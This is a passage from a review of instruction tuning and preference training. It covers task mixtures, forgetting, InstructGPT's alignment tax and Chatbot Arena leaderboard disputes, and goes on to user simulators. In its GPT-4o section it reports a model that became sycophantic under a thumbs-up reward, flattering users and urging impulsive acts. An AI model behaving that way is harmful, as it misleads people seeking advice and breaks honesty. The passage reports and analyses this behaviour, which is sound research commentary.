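More tasks don't help much if they all come in an unfamiliar format. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on different task collections and tested it on MMLU without worked examples. It scored 35.6 after training on the roughly 1,600 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions and 41.4 after training on FLAN's 62 datasets. One explanation they cite is that the larger collection's input format is unusual.

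The same thing happened in the other direction when Wang and colleagues tested T0 on their held-out tasks. T0 scored 32.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. That was barely more than the 30.2 scored by the untuned T5. The researchers suspect that their instructions looked too different from T0's training prompts. Their own model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, while InstructGPT, a much larger model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback, scored 52.1. Part of that lead probably comes from familiarity, because Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test.

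Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of prompt format. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same tasks, each with one of three formats: a task definition, two worked examples, or both. They then tested each model with all three formats.

| Trained with | Tested with definition only | Tested with examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
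| Examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Three models were trained on the same tasks, one with only definitions in its prompts, one with only examples, and one with both. The model trained only with examples lost more than half its score when it was given a definition instead. The model trained with both came within three points of the model trained specifically for each format, even though its own training prompts never contained a definition or examples alone.

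Training on a mix of prompt formats can improve performance on each format. When Longpre and colleagues removed prompts with worked examples from training, MMLU scores fell from 52.4 to 38.7 on tests with examples and from 50.3 to 47.3 on tests without them, although they had expected a trade-off between the two formats. Including as little as 5% of prompts with examples in the training data was enough to improve scores on tests without them.

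The evidence on wording is mixed. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset so that the model wouldn't rely on any one of them, but found almost no difference between training on one, four or ten. Having an instruction did matter. With natural instructions, their model, FLAN, averaged 55.2 on four held-out clusters. The average fell to 37.3 when the training prompts contained only the input, and to 47.0 when both the training and test prompts gave the dataset's name instead of an instruction.

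Sanh and colleagues had 36 contributors write their prompts and encouraged them to be creative. In one prompt, the user says they run the question-and-answer site Quora and asks whether two posts can be merged, which amounts to asking whether two questions mean the same thing. When the average number of prompts per dataset rose from 1 to 5.7, the median score improved on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, and the spread between differently worded test prompts narrowed on 7. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five datasets tested but narrowed the spread on only one. Varied wording seems to make a model more consistent, and more tasks seem to improve its overall performance, but the counts are too small to be sure.

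T0's final step, which raised the average to 8 prompts per dataset, also improved most scores. But the extra prompts reverse the task, for instance by supplying an answer and asking for a plausible question, which makes a new task from the same data. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of reversed tasks separately. Removing them cut MMLU scores without worked examples from 50.3 to 41.7, while scores on the tasks used in training stayed at 73.8. Up to three of FLAN's ten templates are also reversed, so neither the T0 nor the FLAN experiment tests wording alone.

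### Better answers, and fewer of them

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 questions and answers from online forums and how-to guides, wrote 200 more themselves and added 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts and judged the model's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. FLAN's translation scores fit this view.

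Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the variables using a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. They usually trained it on 2,000 examples, and ChatGPT graded its answers from 1 to 6.

- **Prompt variety.** Questions from the forum network Stack Exchange gave better results than wikiHow articles, whose titles nearly all begin with "how to". But the sources also differ in other ways. In the 1,000-example set, the wikiHow answers are more than three times as long.
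- **Response quality.** Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the grade by half a point. The filter chose highly rated answers, but it also dropped short ones and those in the first person, so it selected for an assistant's style as well as for quality.
- **Amount.** Up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no visible difference.

LIMA's 1,000 prompts were chosen to be diverse, so it is not evidence against breadth, though it is sometimes taken that way. Like the plateau at 64 examples per task, it is evidence against relying on quantity alone.

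Results also depend on the choice of test. *LIMIT* (2023) repeated the experiment with two other open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. Models tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples did better than models tuned on larger sets of instruction data when GPT-4 judged the answers, but worse on MMLU and similar exams. Tuning on 1,000 random examples from one of the larger sets was enough to match the exam results of tuning on all 56,200, but the resulting models did poorly with GPT-4 as judge. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind improved results on both kinds of test. Longpre and colleagues mention a similar tension in RLHF, which improves open-ended answers but somewhat lowers scores on academic tests.

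*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of public instruction datasets, likewise found that none was best on every test. The study cut two large collections to 100,000 examples each, close to the size of the others, so their original size can't explain the differences. A dataset that does best on one kind of test may therefore be a poor choice for another.

LIMA's training data also lacked multi-turn conversations, because every example was a single question and answer. When the model was tested in ten such conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 multi-turn dialogues, about 3% of the new training set, and retrained the model from the start. In ten conversations that began from the same prompts, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. The exact figures are uncertain with so few conversations,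 but adding 30 dialogues nearly eliminated failures that were common after training on 1,000 varied questions.

### A data mixture worked through

Researchers can find out what each part of a mixture contributes by leaving out one part at a time, an approach called ablation. Longpre and colleagues did this with six sources in equal proportions: FLAN's datasets, the rest of T0's prompt collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, chain-of-thought data (written-out reasoning), programming, and dialogue. They tested each resulting model on tasks that the full mixture covers, on step-by-step reasoning problems, and on MMLU.

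| Training mixture | Practised tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equal shares | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without FLAN's datasets | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without the T0 prompts | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without Super-NaturalInstructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without programming | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
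| All six, adjusted shares | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Removing the chain-of-thought data lowered the reasoning score by 12.3 points, from 41.4 to 29.1, but lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5. Without FLAN's datasets, the score on tasks used in training fell by 9.6 points, from 64.9 to 55.3, probably because the model was no longer trained on some of them. Removing the T0 prompts hurt MMLU most, lowering it by 2.6 points, but raised the reasoning score by 2.

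An ablation that removes one of six equal training sources also gives the model more practice on the other five. Each remaining source's share of the examples rises from a sixth to a fifth, which means 20% more practice on each if the length of training stays the same. This may be why scores on practised tasks rose when Longpre and colleagues removed any one of four sources. On MMLU, every removal lowered the score. The pattern matches their experiment with 1,836 tasks, in which adding more tasks eventually hurt performance on practised tasks but kept improving it on new ones. Several of the MMLU losses are half a point or less, though, and the published scores have no margins of error.

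Longpre and colleagues used the MMLU ranking to narrow down the proportions for the final mixture, then relied on judgement. The adjusted mixture gained 0.8 points on MMLU and 1.5 on practised tasks, and lost 1.3 on reasoning. Dialogue ranked as the least useful source, because leaving it out lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. But none of the tests is a conversation, so a developer who chose proportions this way could cut the data that an assistant needs for longer or less common conversations and see almost no change in the scores.

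### Reinforcement learning across several domains

Several papers from 2026 study whether training on a mixture of tasks also works for reinforcement learning. They mostly use GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their mixtures cover a few broad domains, such as mathematics, code and science, instead of hundreds of small tasks.

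*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on one domain and tested them on others. Mathematics transferred strongly, science moderately and logic puzzles hardly at all. One domain could also help another without being helped in return. When models were trained on several domains in turn, accuracy could range from high to low depending on the order, so a developer who tries one order and sees interference may be seeing an effect of that order. These are tests of reasoning, so the strong transfer from mathematics doesn't imply that a model trained on it will also be better at playing a customer.

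Joint training, which mixes all domains together, has had both good and bad results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains. Both attempted the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 64 times each. The broader model was more accurate on 16 problems, less accurate on 11 and equal on 3. The paper concludes that the gains outweigh the interference. The count alone is weak evidence for this, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time if each model were equally likely to do better on each of the 27 untied problems. The result does suggest that training on the other domains did not greatly harm the model's mathematics.

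*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model performed much worse when trained on four domains together than when trained on each separately, though the gap varied by domain. The paper attributes this to interference, in which an update that helps with one domain undoes part of what the model learned for another.

Splitting a training budget across domains can produce a similar gap without any such conflict. If a training run lasts 1,000 steps and uses 128 prompts per step, a model trained only on mathematics trains on 128,000 mathematics prompts, while a model that divides each step equally among four domains trains on 32,000. The second model might do worse at mathematics only because it had less practice, in which case longer training would close the gap. To distinguish conflict from lack of practice, researchers have to compare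 models after the same number of prompts from each domain, as well as after the same number of steps.

The design of *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) helps to locate the interference. The paper trains the same base model in three ways: separately on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing; on an equal mix of all four; and on one after another, starting with code and ending with creative writing. Training in sequence lets researchers check earlier skills each time they add a domain. Creative writing also represents what people ask of assistants better than another domain with a single correct answer would.

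### What narrow tuning makes a model forget

Tuning on a single task often damages skills the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures it as the average drop on M tasks other than the one being trained:

drop = (1/M) · Σⱼ (score on task j before training − score on task j after)

If scores on three other tasks go from 60, 70 and 50 to 48, 73 and 50, the drops are 12, −3 and 0, and the average drop is 3. The result depends on which other tasks are chosen, so a developer who checks only exams won't notice if the model has become worse at group conversations.

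*Retaining by Doing* found that SFT on answers from a larger model caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, across several tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion. It trained dozens of models with each method, using the same prompts but different settings, and kept those with the least forgetting at each level of gain on the new task. Among these, the SFT models forgot a substantial amount as they improved on the new task, while the reinforcement learning models forgot much less.

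*RL's Razor* links the difference to how far tuning moves a model from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used as the penalty in RLHF. Models that had moved further had forgotten more. Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less because it can only strengthen answers that the model already writes some of the time. SFT may train a model on an answer it would almost never have written, adjusting the weights until that answer becomes likely.

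Distance may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence alone did not fully predict what a 3-billion-parameter model forgot when it was tuned on science questions. SFT also did more damage than reinforcement learning to the internal circuits that supported earlier skills. The model forgot less with reinforcement learning but learned the new task more slowly.

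*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically how training on correct examples can still cause forgetting. An example answer has both content and style. "Yes" and "Yes, certainly", for instance, have the same content but different styles. SFT trains the model to reproduce both, and learning the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. Rewarding correctness doesn't have this effect, because all correct versions get the same reward. The proof covers only a very simple model that outputs a single token. If the same happens in full-sized assistants, the uniform style that Zhou and colleagues chose for LIMA's answers may have caused forgetting that their tests weren't designed to detect.

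*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that poor settings cause much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. With smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, SFT achieved comparable gains on the new task with only a little forgetting. Developers usually choose settings by the new task's score alone, which the paper finds can cause severe forgetting. With better settings, SFT was highly competitive with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. This narrows the case against SFT but doesn't overturn *RL's Razor*, which also varied the settings and compared SFT with reinforcement learning itself.

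A model that seems to have forgotten a skill may still have it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a study in which Kotha and colleagues (2024) concluded that tuning skews how a model infers which task it faces but does not erase the ability. Jiang and colleagues (2024) similarly traced most of the decline they saw to a loss of instruction-following. If so, an assistant tuned almost entirely on answering questions might still be able to write a convincing complaint from a customer, but mistake the request for a complaint to resolve.

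## Tuning to one group's prompts and preferences

Even a varied set of training prompts comes from particular people, and so do the ratings used in RLHF. A model tuned to one group's requests and tastes may serve other people less well, or lose skills that the group never asked it to use.

### OpenAI's customers and contractors

InstructGPT was an early model trained with RLHF to follow a wide range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, its base model at the time. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers or ranked competing ones. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000.

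These people were a narrow group. OpenAI had admitted most customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, so the ratings partly reflect OpenAI's preferences. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time.

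Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences. The improvement carried over to new customers and new raters, although both came from the same sources as the old ones.

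Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the public task collections behind FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They compared both models with a version of InstructGPT that had only been through SFT, on roughly 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won about 27%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The SFT prompts came partly from customers and partly from the contractors, who based some of theirs on uses that people had described when applying for access. A small set of prompts written with such uses in mind thus prepared the model better for customers' requests than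 a far larger set of public tasks. However, the contractors who judged the answers had also written the examples for the SFT model, which probably gave it an advantage.

### The alignment tax

While the contractors' ratings went up, scores on several public language tests went down. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to do what people want also makes it worse at some tasks. The table shows results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. "With examples" means that the prompt included worked examples.

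| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage), with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic), with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
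| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage), with examples | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points but raised the RTE score by nearly 10. SFT alone lowered the SQuADv2 score by only 4 points, so most of that loss appeared with reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which compared the two methods as alternatives, whereas OpenAI used one after the other. On DROP without worked examples, SFT alone accounted for most of the loss.

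### Mixing pre-training text back in

To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective:

J_mix(π) = J(π) + γ · M(π)

where

- J(π) is the usual objective, the reward minus the penalty, computed on customers' prompts;
- M(π) is the average log-probability that the model gives to passages from its pre-training text;
- γ sets how heavily those passages count.

One part of each update now makes high-scoring answers to customers more likely, and the other makes ordinary text more likely, as pre-training did. If a change raised the reward but made the model much worse at predicting a newspaper article, for example, the second term would fall and count against the change. Setting γ to 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

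The mixture reversed all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on translation. On DROP, it reversed about three quarters of the loss with worked examples but only 15% without them. The contractors' preferences hardly changed, so the mixture did the customers little harm.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they measured the distance from the original pre-trained model and raised the penalty's weight to 100 times its default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One would expect this from the objective, since training computes the penalty only on customers' prompts.

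The versions with and without pre-training text had the same base model, customer prompts and reward model, so comparing them gives good evidence that the added text reduced the loss. But when the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long with the mixture, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's, so the mixture doesn't remove the problem permanently. None of these tests puts the model in a different conversational role, so the results don't show whether the mixture would help there.

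Ouyang and colleagues give only hand-picked examples of how InstructGPT handles unfamiliar requests. It could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, though both were rare in its tuning data. However, it often replied in English to instructions in another language. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories, which they suspect happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. InstructGPT also hedged on questions with a clear answer, which they attribute partly to having told contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty.

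### Adding Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model and publish a ranking that developers often advertise. A model that leads another by 400 points is expected to win ten votes against it for every one it loses.

The visitors are another particular group, and they lean towards software developers, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentions Chaucer. Visitors also repeat one another's prompts. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Training on one month's prompts therefore gives a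 head start on the next month's.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. The rest came from a private collection covering instruction-following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each run used about 166,000 examples, so Arena data replaced other data instead of adding to it. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size.

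| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative improvement of 112% according to Singh and colleagues, and the first 30% of Arena data brought most of the gain. The base model and length of training stayed the same, so the change in data must account for the gain, apart from chance differences between runs. But conversations from the site can teach a model both what visitors ask and which style of answer they like, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

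Singh and colleagues argue that the gains are highly specific to the Arena and don't generalise more broadly. The MMLU scores only weakly support this. They hardly change, and the model with the most Arena data did better than the one with 30%. With one run per mixture, a two-point gap could be chance. Exam scores can also miss gains in open-ended answers, as they did in *LIMIT*. A better test would use open-ended prompts from a different group of people. This experiment doesn't rule out that a model tuned on Arena data would do better on those too. The researchers also report no separate scores for mathematics, code or languages other than English, so it's unclear what happened to the skills whose training data shrank.

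### The operators' reply and Llama 4

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the 112% figure. It argues that Arena-Hard doesn't represent Chatbot Arena because it is a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one tuned on similar prompts, so the correlation doesn't settle the dispute. If voters agreed with GPT-4o, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, but the experiment can't show that they would. The objection doesn't affect the comparison on Arena-Hard itself.

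Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary rivals.

They also complained that some developers could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models, identifying them by asking each model who had made it. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. The software developer Willison objected that a similar earlier reply had skipped the main point, which was that developers could still choose their top-scoring variant.

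Choosing a variant by its votes fits a model to the voters without training on their data. Some of the resulting lead is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising, but a developer who reported only the higher score would still have gained several places.

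In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (launch text reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable model was a different version. LMArena's operators called the experimental one "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons between it and other models, in which it gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries.

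The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model had ranked second. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A gap that large suggests that tuning for conversation can greatly improve a model's ranking among these voters. But Meta described its changes only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from the style of the answers. They also can't tell from the site's ranking whether the customised model was worse at anything else.

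### ChatGPT's thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation.

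OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user-feedback signal gives them 5 and 9. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. With the same scores but weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own.

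OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons.

- **Fixed test sets.** Results on mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** These users seemed to like the new model. But the trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore partly measured the same reactions that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to flatter could be expected to do well.
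- **Expert testers.** Some found that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called the decision wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which makes excessive agreement riskier.

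The account is first-hand evidence of which tests OpenAI ran and how it made the decision, but weaker evidence of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining a version without the thumbs signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but without a controlled comparison, nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs signal contributed.

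### A personality that spread

A year later, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to a reward meant for only a small share of conversations. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, including for users who hadn't chosen this personality. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

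The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. This doesn't by itself show that training was the cause, because a prompt that demands playfulness should produce more mentions of goblins anyway. OpenAI therefore examined the reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same task without them.

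OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. If mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, for example, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others. The system prompt affected how often the model used the words, but it didn't confine what the model had learned to the Nerdy personality.

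This is stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for the GPT-4o update, because here OpenAI identified a reward that favoured the habit and tracked the habit's growth where the reward didn't apply. Some other part of the training could still have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test that, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit could have spread further because developers often use a model's own answers as SFT examples for later training. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

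OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed the words immediately when they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress them.

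## Assistants asked to play the user

OpenAI's reward for a Nerdy style also changed answers to people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. Training a model to be helpful could similarly carry over when someone asks it to play a customer, a student or anyone else looking for help.

To test an assistant over a long conversation, researchers need someone to play the user. Recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so they often use a user simulator, a model that writes the user's side. This is usually an ordinary assistant prompted to act as a user with a certain goal. Such simulators tend to stay cooperative and well organised where a person would be vague, lose patience or leave, a tendency known as assistant bias. This can distort a test, because an assistant looks better if its simulated users never give up on it.

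### Training on the user's turns

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models called UserLM to write user turns. They started from 478,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. They split the data by user, so the test set contained only users who were not in the training data.

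The method is supervised fine-tuning with the loss mask reversed, so the model is trained to predict only the user's tokens, with the assistant's replies as context. Naous and colleagues made two additions to this method.

- The model receives a general statement of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. Without a statement of intent, nobody could direct the simulator to a particular task. With a fully detailed one, the model merely repeated it.
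- After the assistant's last reply, the model learns to produce a special end-of-conversation token. Real users usually leave without saying so, and the token lets the model do the same.

A conversation with two user messages therefore gives three training examples: the first message, the second message and the ending. The training set of about 344,000 conversations produced just over a million examples. Naous and colleagues used them to tune two of Meta's Llama base models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

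For comparison, they prompted several assistants to act as users. They instructed the assistants to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos, and explained how to end the conversation.

### Predicting what users write

The table shows each model's perplexity on real users' messages, given the statement of intent. PRISM is a separate collection of conversations that UserLM was not trained on.

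| Model size and test set | Base model | Tuned assistant | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, WildChat | 29.09 | 16.08 | 7.78 |
| 1B, PRISM | 53.54 | 20.80 | 10.33 |
| 8B, WildChat | 48.13 | 21.40 | 4.33 |
| 8B, PRISM | 40.86 | 36.29 | 7.42 |

On WildChat, UserLM-8b's perplexity was about a fifth of the 8-billion-parameter assistant's. Some of that advantage comes from familiarity with the site's users, but UserLM-8b's perplexity was also much lower on PRISM.

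The base models did worse than the assistants in every row, so these scores don't show that assistant tuning made the models worse at predicting users. The base models probably did worse because they were trained little on chat layouts or statements of intent, which left them more to infer.

### Six tests of behaviour

A model can predict users' words well and still behave unlike a user, so Naous and colleagues also ran six tests.

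1. How varied are the opening messages? The score is higher if pairs of messages have fewer words in common.
2. Does the model put the intent in its own words? The score is the overlap between its messages and the statement of intent, so lower is better.
3. Does it end the conversation where the real user did?
4. Do its opening messages look human to Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text?
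5. Does it keep the user's role? The user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model fails if it tries to supply one.
6. Does it keep to its goal? The assistant can't answer a question and suggests another topic. The model passes if it declines, with GPT-4o as judge.

All scores are percentages. The two Llama columns are tuned assistants.

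| Test | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-1b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 81.4 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with intent (lower is better) | 15.7 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending (F1) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 63.5 | – |
| Looks human | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeps user role | 77.6 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 94.0 | – |
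| Keeps to goal | 55.0 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 | – |

The score for endings, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's endings that were in the right place) with recall R (the share of real endings that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o-mini had high precision but very low recall. It was usually right when it ended a conversation, but it nearly always kept talking when it should have stopped. For example, if 90% of its endings were right but it found only 8% of the real ones, its F1 would be about 15%.

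In the role test, GPT-4o offered an answer to its own question 61% of the time. The test has no human score for comparison, and a person who asks a quiz question may well have a guess, so never offering an answer isn't necessarily the most realistic result.

Despite its high scores, UserLM-8b isn't reliable without supervision. Naous and colleagues also had it hold coding and mathematics conversations with GPT-4o, which solved fewer tasks than it did with simulated users based on GPT models. For that experiment, they had to stop UserLM-8b from opening messages with "I", "You" or "Here", and they discarded any message longer than 25 words or that repeated earlier text. They also blocked the end-of-conversation token, so the experiment didn't use the model's ability to end a conversation.

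### Larger and newer assistants

In their abstract, Naous and colleagues report "the surprising finding that better assistants yield worse simulators." They base this on comparing a smaller Llama model with a larger one, and GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. They write that the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on one of the six tests, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on two. In their published scores, the larger Llama model and GPT-4o each did better on three, though two of the Llama model's three wins are by less than a tenth of a point.

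Whether the larger model plays the user better depends on the test. GPT-4o had more varied openings than GPT-4o-mini and reworded the intent more, but it was worse at ending conversations, keeping to its goal and staying in the user's role. The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at keeping to its goal. Only on the role test did the smaller model do clearly better in both pairs. The larger Llama assistant also had higher perplexity on users' messages than the smaller one. On WildChat the larger base model did too, so assistant tuning can't be the whole explanation. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

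The scores better support the weaker claim that a larger assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. UserLM-8b, by contrast, beat UserLM-1b on all six tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found a similar difference when it used simulators to train assistants. Building the simulator on a larger model produced significantly better assistants if the simulator was fine-tuned on users' messages, but not if it was an assistant playing the user.

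The most recent comparison comes from Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They gave each simulator 2,000 statements of intent from WildChat and ran four conversations for each. A conversation counted as valid if it met four conditions:

- the simulator didn't copy the intent, repeat its own messages or slip into the assistant's role;
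- it ended the conversation;
- it conveyed at least 80% of the details in the intent;
- at least one of three detectors rated its messages as more likely human than not.

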